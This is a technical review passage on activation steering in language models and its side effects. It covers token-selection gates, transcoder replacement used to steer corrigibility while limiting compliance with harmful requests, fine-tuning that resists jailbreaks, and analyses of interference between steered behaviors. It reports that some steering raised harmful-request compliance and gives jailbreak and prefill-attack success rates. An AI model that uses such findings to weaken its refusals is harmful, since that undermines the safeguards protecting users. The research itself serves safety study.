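The best steering strength also rises as the share of steered tokens falls. *A Coin Flip Per Token* describes share and strength as interchangeable ways to get the same change in behavior. If that is right, steering every token at half strength might work as well as steering half of them at full strength. The study doesn't compare the two at settings that change behavior equally.

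In the idealized layer, spreading the push evenly is actually better. Steering half the tokens at strength α adds the same total amount as steering all of them at α/2, but causes twice the squared interference:

½ × α² = 0.5α², compared with 1 × (α/2)² = 0.25α²

Random gating therefore can't reduce interference more than lowering the steering strength does. If it did less damage for the same steering effect, the reason would have to be something else, such as the text recovering during the unsteered tokens.

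All these tests use three safeguards to limit the damage from steering. After each edit, the method rescales the activation to its original length and keeps its component along v between 0 and 40. It also penalizes repeated words when the model generates text. In one test on Gemma, the safeguards together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30. They, rather than the gate, may explain much of the good fluency in these experiments.

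### Choosing tokens on a fixed budget

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied only the rule that picks which tokens to steer, keeping the direction, strength and target share of steered tokens the same. They tested toxicity, fear and sadness on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The actual share of steered tokens stayed within four percentage points of the target.

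Their simpler rule, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers the tokens that are least aligned with the goal. It steers a token if

h·u ≤ τ

where u points toward the desired behavior and τ is a threshold that produces the chosen share. To reduce toxicity, CFP therefore steers the tokens with the most toxicity in their activations.

CFP looks only at the current token. Closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account. It measures how far the current token falls short of a target level of alignment, in standard deviations, and calls this the error e. It then updates a running average ē and steers with probability p:

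ē = 0.8 ē(previous) + 0.2 e

p = p₀ + e + 0.2 ē

The rule limits p to between 0 and 1, and the constant p₀ sets the average share of tokens steered. A lasting problem gets more steering than a brief one. Suppose p₀ is −0.6 and the current token has an error of 1. If the running average was 0 before this token, it rises to 0.2, and the chance of steering is 44%. If the text has been off target for a while, the running average is close to 1, and the chance is 60%.

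Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this feedback settles instead of oscillating, as long as alignment responds linearly to steering and the settings stay within certain limits. The proof doesn't explain why choosing which tokens to steer helps. They point out that if every steered token improved alignment equally, any choice of tokens would give the same average result.

The choice of tokens mattered most when steering only a small share of them. At the lowest shares, CFP and CLABS had two to three times the effect of steering randomly chosen tokens. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on emotions. The rules for choosing tokens had similar effects once they steered nearly every token.

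They also did less damage. The next table shows Gemma's perplexity when it was steered away from toxicity while answering ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered.

| Share of tokens steered | Random | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

CFP did less damage when steering 80% of the tokens than random steering did with 50%. Leaving out the best-aligned fifth of the tokens removed about three-quarters of the damage caused by steering all of them, so steering seems to do the most harm at those tokens. By leaving them alone, CFP works much like the floor in activation capping.

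A separate test measured effect and damage on the same texts, with half the tokens steered and at most 64 tokens per text:

| Rule | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

CLABS doubles the effect of random steering and nearly eliminates the rise in perplexity. Most of the gain comes from using the current token. The running average adds 0.03, not much more than the variation between runs (0.02).

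The doubling may not occur in other setups. In the earlier coin-flip study, steering a random half of the tokens reduced toxicity 90% as much as steering 87% of them, so a better rule for choosing tokens could add little. The two studies used the same model and steering strength but different toxic examples and text lengths.

Steering the same share of tokens also doesn't guarantee the same average change along v, because the safeguard keeps the component along v between 0 and 40. To reduce toxicity in Gemma, Eshraghi and colleagues subtract 35. Ignoring the rescaling, a token with a component of 50 drops to 15 and loses the full 35. A token at 10 stops at 0 and loses only 10, and one at −10 rises to 0. CFP picks tokens with high components, so it probably removes more of the component per steered token than random steering does. This could account for some of its stronger effect, but not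 for its lower perplexity.

Fluent answers were not always good answers. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered 80% of Gemma's tokens toward fear, perplexity was 29.8 with CLABS and 44.8 with random steering. But GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, picked the steered answer over the unsteered one only 41% of the time with CLABS and 39% with random steering. Adding fear where it doesn't belong probably makes an answer worse, even if the answer is fluent.

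The judge can also favor weak steering. One rule steers only where the model is most uncertain about the next token. When it steered 20% of tokens in the toxicity test, it won 59% of GPT-5 mini's comparisons, more than CFP (53%) or CLABS (53%), but its effect on behavior was among the weakest.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

CFP and CLABS spread a budget over the whole text. A rule can also steer only when a specific event occurs. In 2024, Tilde Research's *Sieve* applied this idea at Benchify, a company that uses language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. Benchify wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, because tests that used ordinary string functions raised fewer false alarms. The model kept using regular expressions anyway. Benchify's prompt already contained many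 instructions, and rewording it to fix this problem made the model break other instructions.

Sieve uses SAE features that are active when the model is writing a regular expression. Its per-token version steers away from these features only on tokens where they are active. Tilde Research compared this version with a per-input gate, constant SAE steering, CAA and linear probes on Gemma and Llama models. It reports that the SAE methods were Pareto dominant, meaning no other method offered a better trade-off between control and side effects.

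This is encouraging because the task came from a real user rather than a benchmark. However, the comparison leaves out the simple baseline of searching the output for regular expressions and regenerating it if there are any, which the team had not considered. This baseline may be less convenient than it sounds, because the model often commits to a regular expression several lines before writing it, for example by not importing the tools for another solution. The program would then have to regenerate a whole block of code.

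The number of attempts needed when regenerating also depends on the number of rules. If the model breaks one rule 10% of the time, it needs 1.11 attempts on average. With 20 such rules, each broken independently, it needs 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2. Steering that lowered each failure rate to 1% would reduce this to about 1.2. For Benchify's single remaining problem, regenerating could still have been the better choice. It would take less compute to go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment telling the model not to use regular expressions, and continue from there.

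The probes may also have been weaker than necessary, because a probe's quality depends on its training examples. Someone skilled at generating data might have built one that detects regular expressions as well as the SAE features do. Benchify had not put the method into production because it was working on other parts of its product.

Sieve's advantage over a prompt may come mostly from editing only the tokens where its features are active. A prompt's instruction is present on every input and competes with all the other instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that these features detect regular expressions precisely, but weaker evidence that their directions are free of interference.

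### A smaller dose or a better choice?

The perplexity results for Gemma roughly separate the effect of steering fewer tokens from the effect of choosing which ones to steer. Steering every token raises perplexity by 18.2 points. Steering a random half reduces that increase by 11.0 points, and using CLABS to choose the half reduces it by another 6.3. So when half the tokens are steered, almost two-thirds of the improvement comes from steering fewer tokens.

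The split depends on the share, however:

| Share of tokens steered | Damage avoided by the smaller dose | Further damage avoided by choosing tokens with CLABS |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 13.4 |

Choosing the tokens well is more useful than lowering the dose. A smaller dose usually weakens the intended effect too, so it is often just milder steering. Choosing the tokens well strengthens the effect and reduces the damage, which makes it a better edit when methods are compared at equal effect, even though the vector is the same.

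Steering at fewer tokens reduces any kind of damage, just as gating whole prompts does, so neither gain shows that features can be edited without interference. A gate could exploit superposition by steering only where the overlapping features are inactive, but CFP and CLABS select tokens only by their alignment with the target, which gives no direct information about the other features.

Their success also fits a simpler explanation without overlap, in which steering a token that is already aligned with the target pushes its activation too far. A more informative gate would choose among equally aligned tokens based on whether the features that overlap with the target are active. If steering at the same strength and with the same effect did less damage where those features are inactive, overlap would be a likely cause of the difference.

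## Does a wider, sparser layer make steering cleaner?

Better vectors, levels and gates all leave the model's layers as they are. If side effects arise because features share too few dimensions, widening the edited layer should reduce them. For the idealized layer with 16,384 features, going from 2,304 to 8,192 dimensions would lower the minimum total interference from 6.1 to 1, and going to 16,384 would bring it to zero. Researchers can't easily widen a trained model, but they can replace one of its parts or train a new model that keeps its features further apart.

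### Replacing one MLP with a transcoder

Supervised transcoder replacement (STR), the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of one layer, the block that processes each token's activation separately. Its substitute is a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using a much wider middle stage in which few features are active at once:

z = φ(xW_enc + b_enc)

y = zW_dec + b_dec

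Here x is the input to the MLP, φ sets most entries of z to zero, and y replaces the MLP's output. The list z has 65,536 entries in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and 131,072 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering changes only 256 of them, which Yu and colleagues select by comparing examples of the target behavior with examples of its opposite.

They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector and freeze the rest of the model. The training loss gives equal weight to three goals:

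1. With steering on, the model should prefer the target answers.
2. With steering on, it should respond to harmful requests as the original model does without steering.
3. With steering off, it should match the original model on target questions, harmful requests and general text.

Yu and colleagues then discarded the temporary vector, froze the transcoder and fit ordinary steering methods to z. They tested CAA, OPIUM (which has its own protection objective) and a supervised vector optimized only for the target.

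The target was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. The side effect was compliance with harmful requests. Training used harmful requests from one dataset, SALAD-Bench, and the main test used 1,073 requests from three others. This table shows the percentage of those requests that the models complied with, according to a judge model:

| Method | Gemma 4B, original | Gemma 4B, STR | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, STR | Gemma 12B, original | Gemma 12B, STR |
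|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.4 | 10.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| CAA | 45.9 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Supervised vector | 42.5 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 15.4 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| OPIUM | 38.9 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 26.3 | 12.4 |

The next table shows the average probability, in percent, that the models gave to the corrigible answer on 716 two-choice questions:

| Method | Gemma 4B, original | Gemma 4B, STR | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, STR | Gemma 12B, original | Gemma 12B, STR |
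|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.1 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| CAA | 80.3 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| Supervised vector | 79.7 | 79.6 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| OPIUM | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 84.1 |

STR removes most of the rise in compliance on both Gemma models, with similar or higher corrigibility. On Llama, the supervised vector improves on both measures, while CAA becomes safer but loses about a point of corrigibility. OPIUM also loses a little corrigibility, and its small drop in compliance could be noise.

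Some of the corrigibility comes from the replacement itself, which raises it by 1.4 to 5.0 points before any steering. From this higher baseline, steering adds less corrigibility with STR than without it in eight of the nine comparisons. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, the supervised vector adds 5.9 points with STR, compared with 8.9 without it. But it raises compliance by only 1.8 points with STR, compared with 24.1 without it, so weaker steering is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

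The averages also hide a side effect within the target behavior. With STR, the supervised vector made Gemma-3-4B more willing to accept changes that would make it less helpful, honest and harmless, but its willingness to accept changes that would make it more so fell from 92.6% without steering to 90.4%. Yu and colleagues report no benchmark of general ability, so any harm the replacement does to knowledge or reasoning is unknown.

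### Does the extra width explain the improvement?

The transcoder is wide only in the middle. Its output has to fit into the same residual stream as before, and the later layers that read this stream are unchanged. In the Llama version, steering z by αv changes the output to

y′ = y + αvW_dec

The last term is the same for every input, so this simply adds a fixed vector. The minimum interference for later layers still depends on the width of the residual stream, and the transcoder's 131,072 features do not lower it.

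Training can still reduce the damage by changing the decoder so that the steerable features add up to a less harmful vector. It can also make the transcoder write a stronger refusal signal for harmful requests, so that the same steering no longer turns a refusal into compliance. Yu and colleagues tested neither explanation. However, with STR, CAA lowered Llama's compliance from 16.3% to 14.4%, whereas an edit that affected only corrigibility would have left it unchanged. The difference is small, but it fits better with a layer that has learned to protect refusals than with one that has only separated them from corrigibility.

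The Gemma version more plausibly exploits sparsity. Steering can't push a feature below zero, so a negative push removes only the activation that is already there. Both Gemma models improved more than Llama, but they also had much more damage to repair.

Yu and colleagues don't report two controls that would help separate the effect of width from that of training: a transcoder of the same width trained only to imitate the MLP, and the original MLP trained with the same three goals. The three unseen datasets don't separate these effects either, because they test the same kind of behavior that the training protected. If the wider layer kept features apart, steering should also do less damage to behaviors the training didn't protect, such as following instructions or answering factual questions. A single side-effect measure is a weak test of this, because Yang and colleagues found that even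 methods with no overall advantage over prompting could beat it on individual capability measures.

The Llama results also show that extra width isn't always necessary for clean steering. On the original model, OPIUM raised corrigibility by 4.0 points and compliance by only 0.3. A better vector was enough there, but the same method did not prevent large side effects on Gemma.

### Protection training without a wider layer

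The closest substitute for the missing control with an ordinary MLP is KL-then-steer, which Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Steering Without Side Effects*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B to keep its answers to ordinary questions the same under many different steering vectors, by minimizing the KL divergence between the steered model and the original unsteered one. This added no dimensions to the model. They then steered the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

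At the strongest setting, jailbreaks succeeded 17.6% of the time against both the fine-tuned and original models, and attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer succeeded 74% of the time against both. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, steering lowered the original model's score from 6.53 to 4.67, while the fine-tuned model scored 5.17 with steering. Fine-tuning therefore prevented about a quarter of the loss for the same resistance to these attacks. At a weaker setting, the fine-tuned model scored 6.43, close to the unsteered level, and the original scored 6.05, though their resistance differed slightly.

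Steering still works on jailbreaks after this training, even though the training teaches the model to ignore the added vectors. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to how different jailbreaks look from the training questions. In effect, the model has learned to respond less to steering on ordinary prompts than on others. The same fine-tuned model also had fewer side effects when they steered it away from agreeing with users' wrong answers, a task it had not been trained for.

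KL-then-steer changes many layers and protects general helpfulness, so its gains aren't directly comparable with STR's. But it shows that training alone can reduce side effects at a fixed width.

### Models with built-in concepts

A model can also learn from the start to use a separate unit for each concept. Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built at the company Guide Labs, has a module for this just before its output. The module rewrites the final activation as

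h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, û does the same for concepts without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Training uses text labeled with more than 33,000 concepts, and there are three times as many unlabeled ones.

Madsen and colleagues write that this design avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. That removes a common source of error, which is having to estimate a direction after training. But the vectors still overlap, since a model of this size has only a few thousand dimensions for over 130,000 concepts. The roughly 100,000 unlabeled concepts are especially crowded, because the module reads and writes all of them through 256 dimensions. If they were evenly spread, the minimum interference from changing one would be over 380, compared with 6.1 in the Gemma example. The final version of the module keeps only the 32 strongest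 known concepts and the 128 strongest unlabeled ones on each token, which should hide much of this interference.

Steering has side effects in Steerling. Before any training for steering, adding a concept's vector lowered the quality of Steerling's text from 1.11 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting expressed the concept slightly less strongly than steering, but the text had a quality of 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the fact that the model never encountered such edits during training.

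Subtracting a concept caused a more specific side effect. When Madsen and colleagues removed the direct contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the output, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. These words had negative readings along the concept's direction, so subtracting the direction raised them, just as subtracting one feature in the triangle raises the other two. The researchers fixed this by lowering only the words with positive readings. This works at the output because an edit there can treat each word separately, which no single vector added to an earlier layer can do.

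They also ran a comparison that keeps the architecture fixed. Two versions of the model received the same further training, except that one also practiced responding to added concept vectors. Scores are from 0 to 2:

| Version | Concept expressed | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering practice | 1.208 | 0.989 |
| With steering practice | 1.244 | 1.139 |

Practice improved quality without weakening the effect, and scores on five benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. Both versions had the same number of dimensions, so the gain can't have come from extra dimensions.

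How much the concept module reduces capability is harder to determine. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six other models of similar size, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also compared smaller models trained with and without the module. They found a modest shift in how performance improves with computing power, and no sign of a penalty that grows with scale.

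Another design uses a separate encoder for the steering signal. In Mancelle-3B, from *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this encoder receives a list of concepts that the coming text should contain or avoid. The part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. During pretraining, the lists describe the text that actually comes next, so the model learns how each concept should affect its writing. Mancelle's steering was stronger than prompting or activation steering on comparable open models, and its text stayed fluent. A smaller version also beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same training recipe. This is good evidence for training a model to be steered, but the separate encoder doesn't add dimensions to the stream where the text is processed.

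Other projects attach named concepts to an existing model. *AlignSAE* (2025), for example, trains an SAE with one reserved feature per concept. In steering tests on held-out questions, strengthening the correct concept greatly reduced perplexity, while strengthening a wrong one did not. Fluency and coherence held up in 70 judged texts. The tests used only the kind of data the model was trained on, so they would not reveal side effects on other abilities.

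### Sparse weights and many experts

Weight-sparse transformers target superposition more directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many of them. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

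For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Fixing everything outside the circuit at average values preserved performance, while removing the circuit severely harmed it.

These tests show that the circuits matter for their tasks, but they don't measure side effects. That would require removing one circuit and testing the model on the other tasks. The wiring suggests that this would do some damage to those tasks. The main components for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9. Six components for counting nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that concepts remain somewhat spread across components that do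 other work, and they suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model even under these constraints.

They also used a sparse model to steer an ordinary one by translating a change in the sparse model's quotation-mark feature into a change in the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other quotation mark, but the translated edit still acts on the ordinary model's crowded activations. Using sparse models directly would avoid this, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

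Removing single weights gives a finer test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) checked how often a short explanation could account for the effect of removing one nonzero weight. It could for 15% of the weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in the dense Pythia-70M. In another pair of models, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. The effects of ablation are easier to explain in sparse models, but even there, no short explanation was found for most weights.

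The clearest evidence that a wider layer makes ablation cleaner comes from image classifiers. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) divides a layer into experts, smaller blocks that handle different inputs, and removes them one at a time. Ideally, removing an expert would eliminate all accuracy on one class and leave the other classes unaffected. A removal that changes nothing is also far from this ideal, so an edit can't get a perfect score just by being weak. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the results moved steadily closer to the ideal. With 32 experts, a single expert could handle images of alligators, limousines and a quilt.

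Language models can have far more experts than that, but adding experts doesn't always add parameters in proportion. *Monet* has 262,144 experts per layer and uses them to remove knowledge by subject or language. Its parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts, so the experts share many parameters. Editing one expert by changing shared parameters would also change others.

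## Do the side effects that remain look like interference between features?

If overlapping directions cause side effects, steering one feature should mostly disturb the features whose readout directions overlap with the steering vector, and the disturbance should be worst where directions are crowded. Side effects caused by contaminated vectors or by real dependence between behaviors needn't follow that pattern.

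### What interference predicts

As in the idealized layer, adding a small αv should change the reading of behavior j, along its readout direction rⱼ, by about

α(rⱼ·v)

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that the more positive the dot product of two features' directions, the more likely one feature is to cause a false reading of the other.

For most pairs of features, this product should be tiny. In the earlier Gemma calculation, a typical overlap was about 0.02, which is also the typical overlap between a feature and a random direction. Steering with random vectors therefore gives a rough measure of background interference. A much larger side effect must have a more specific cause, such as two directions that are unusually close together.

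A nonzero dot product between the vectors for two behaviors isn't enough to show whether their features overlap or one behavior depends on the other. In the earlier example, the model uses formality to suppress jokes, so the direction that best predicts how funny the finished text will be includes some negative formality. Its dot product with the formality vector is therefore nonzero, even if the model stores formality and humor at right angles.

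### Steering 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affects all the others. The behaviors range from giving examples and asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and steered three models with it at five strengths. Each model answered 96 prompts four times for every behavior and strength, giving about 128,000 answers per model.

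A separate judge model graded every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each side effect is the average change in a grade from the lowest steering strength to the highest. The team generally kept the strength low enough that perplexity rose by no more than 20%, so gibberish explains little of what they found.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
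| Behaviors with a working steering vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those side effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by the strongest pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Variance explained by cosine similarity of the vectors | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

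Some side effects are large. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its grade for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering it toward minimal answers lowered its grade for giving examples by 0.92. The number of side effects also varies widely. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

Random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That is about 3% of a typical significant side effect, so background interference from scattered directions can't explain the side effects in the table. The control used only six combinations and one random seed, but the difference is very large.

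However, the experiment can't rule out weak interference, because it could only reliably detect side effects of about 0.1 points or more. Superposition predicts thousands of smaller disturbances for evenly spread features, and these would not appear in the table.

### One pattern behind most of the variance

The strongest pattern runs from elaborate answers to terse ones. Steering a model toward the elaborate end increases initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together, and reduces punchy writing and minimal answers. Overall, the side effects vary in about five independent ways, compared with 23 to 26 when the team shuffled the table's entries.

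A few shared patterns suggest that the behaviors depend on one another, since scattered overlaps would look more like the shuffled table. A thorough answer, for instance, will include more examples and can't also be minimal.

But dependence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the same behaviors should then also rise and fall together in ordinary answers. When Ong and colleagues checked answers written without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance and had little in common with the pattern under steering. Side effects were also no more common between behaviors that almost never occur together in ordinary answers, and similarity between the written definitions of two behaviors predicted side effects very poorly.

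The difference could arise because the steering vectors encode more than their target behaviors. Most of the 67 behaviors, such as citing sources, stating assumptions or offering alternatives, take extra words. The examples that show a behavior may therefore be more elaborate than those that suppress it, in which case many of the vectors would share a component for saying more. Consistent with this, the more a vector lengthened answers, the harder it tended to push along the main pattern (a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 in each model). But length alone explains at most 19% of the variance, so the side effect isn't just added length.

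A direct test would remove the shared component from the vectors and steer with them again. Ong and colleagues removed it only when comparing the vectors, so their results can't distinguish contamination from dependence.

The main pattern accounts for most of the variance, but about half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside it. Much of the effect on safety behaviors falls outside the pattern in the Gemma models, though the pattern accounts for more of that effect in Qwen.

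The size of a side effect depends more on the affected behavior than on the steered one. The affected behavior alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behavior explains only 5% to 15%. Some behaviors are evidently easy to change with almost any steering vector. The overlap between two particular directions can't explain this, but a readout direction with a large norm or a reading close to a threshold could.

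### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

A common safety check compares a new steering vector with the vector for a behavior worth protecting, such as refusal. If their cosine similarity is near zero, the new vector supposedly won't affect that behavior. This check failed in Ong and colleagues' data, where vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not increase refusal more. Across all behaviors, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance.

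One reason is that side effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this, and most of these reversals held up on retesting with separate halves of the prompts. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so for these pairs it must predict one of the two signs incorrectly.

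It is tempting to conclude that overlap can't be the cause, since two directions overlap equally whichever one comes first. But interference runs from the direction an edit writes to the direction later computation reads, and these can differ for the same behavior. Here is an example in two dimensions:

| | Vector added to steer it | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2) |
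| Behavior B | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1) |

Adding A's vector raises the reading for A by 1 and the reading for B by 1/2. Adding B's vector raises the reading for B by 1 and lowers the reading for A by 1/2. The side effects have opposite signs, and the cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is zero.

The asymmetry therefore refutes the cosine test but not superposition. It doesn't support superposition either, because this example has only two features in two dimensions. A better vector, (0.8, −0.4), would raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged. To show that superposition causes side effects, a researcher would have to find some that remain even with the best possible vector.

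*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry, using groups of directions instead of single vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, edits to the categories "deceptive or malicious" and "against policy" spread to many other categories, while edits to "harmful" had more local effects. Pairs with high overlap could interact, but overlap did not reliably predict how strongly, and some pairs with little overlap had strong effects on each other. These low-overlap pairs are the hardest to explain by shared directions and fit better with one behavior influencing another.

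Making steering vectors perpendicular also does not reliably remove side effects. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim on personality traits, where side effects persisted after the vectors were made perpendicular. In the example above, the vectors are already perpendicular, and both side effects remain.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

If side effects depend on written and read directions, it should be possible to predict them by estimating both. Ong and colleagues do this using between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model:

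1. For each behavior j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's grade from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier.
3. Predict the side effect of steering behavior i on behavior j as (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

The steering vector and the probe play different roles, so A's predicted effect on B can differ from B's predicted effect on A. The method also works for behaviors that have no working steering vector.

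The team tested it on the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. The forecast had the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of these pairs in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well, so these figures support the written-and-read account less strongly than they appear to. On the pairs it flagged, its sign was correct 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and in a matched comparison the differences were within the noise. The map had a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a vector it had not seen. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Noise in the measurements limited the achievable correlation to about 0.9.

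Most of the remaining error comes from the readout directions. Using the actual change in the later activations instead of the predicted one improved the forecasts only in Gemma-3-12B. Fitting new readout directions to the measured side effects of other steering vectors raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70.

| Change in activations | Readout direction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
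|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the map | Probe from ordinary text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured | Probe from ordinary text | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Measured | Fitted to other side effects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The last row requires steering the model many times first, so it is not a forecast. But it is good evidence that a fixed linear readout can capture much of how a behavior responds to steering, and that this readout differs from the direction that best detects the behavior in ordinary text. When the team shuffled which side effects belonged to which vector, the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.23, so the common patterns alone don't explain the improvement.

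Interference would produce this kind of linear relationship, but so would a contaminated vector or dependence between behaviors, as in the example of formality and jokes. The forecasts show that side effects are systematic, but not which of these causes produces them.

### Do crowded features steer less cleanly?

SAE features allow a more direct test of crowding. Duan's comparison of predictors, mentioned earlier for GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, covers 300 features in each of four models. It measures how many later features an edit changes and how consistently the edit pushes the output in one direction across contexts.

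Crowding is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its nearest neighbors. The SAE uses the encoder vector in the table to detect the feature.

| Model | Average crowding | Best single predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.39 | Crowding | Number of features moved | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.37 | Direct effect on output tokens | Number of features moved | 0.39 |
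| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | Length of the encoder vector | Consistency | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | Direct effect on output tokens | Number of features moved | 0.46 |

The results in GPT-2-small are what we would expect from interference. Crowded features changed more of the later features, and their effects were less consistent. This was not simply because they were pushed harder, since all the model's decoder vectors have the same length.

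Pythia-70M is almost as crowded as GPT-2-small, and in both models crowded features had less consistent effects (in Pythia, the correlation between crowding and consistency was −0.36). But crowding helped predict how many later features would change only in GPT-2-small. In cross-validation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual number in GPT-2-small and −0.05 in Pythia.

The result for Llama partly reflects the strength of the edit. Llama's decoder vectors vary in length, so adding each one once makes stronger edits for some features than for others. The direct effect on output tokens correlated at 0.67 with the total change in the output, and a larger change will usually affect more features.

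Features may also look more crowded in an SAE than they are in the model, because the SAE's dictionary can split one feature into several similar entries.

Duan's comparison of two dictionaries for Llama shows that the choice of dictionary can change the result. One has about 32,000 features per layer and the other about 128,000, while the model, layers and texts are the same. Duan used geometric statistics to select 25 features that should steer cleanly and 25 that shouldn't. With the smaller dictionary, the features expected to steer cleanly moved 17% fewer later features per unit of effect than the others did. With the larger one, they moved 6% more, though this difference could easily be chance.

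Using all the predictors except activation strength worked better, but the benefit also shrank with the larger dictionary. Steering the features predicted to be clean moved 26% fewer later features with the smaller dictionary and 15% fewer with the larger one, and only the 26% reduction was statistically significant. The statistics still predicted side effects in general about as well relative to a feature's frequency, so the larger dictionary did not make steering unpredictable. The model's own features and their overlaps were the same in both cases, so whatever changed must have come from the dictionaries or from the small samples.

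Duan's results support interference as one cause of side effects, most clearly in GPT-2-small, but they don't support using crowding as a general rule for finding features that steer cleanly.

### Steering with an unrelated feature

Another way to isolate overlap is to choose features with unrelated meanings. If steering with one still promotes the other, and does so more when their directions are closer, the effect is less likely to come from a dependence between the concepts.

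Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tried this on Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small. They had a language model describe each SAE feature, then grouped features with similar descriptions. For each target feature, they picked features from other groups, with cosine similarities to the target ranging from near zero to above 0.4. They steered with these features and measured whether the predicted next words moved closer in meaning to the words that activate the target.

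The predictions moved toward the target, and generally moved further when the overlap was higher. This relationship held after the team adjusted for the remaining similarity between the descriptions. This is the most direct evidence here that overlap between directions causes side effects, because the design tries to separate the effect of geometry from the effect of meaning.

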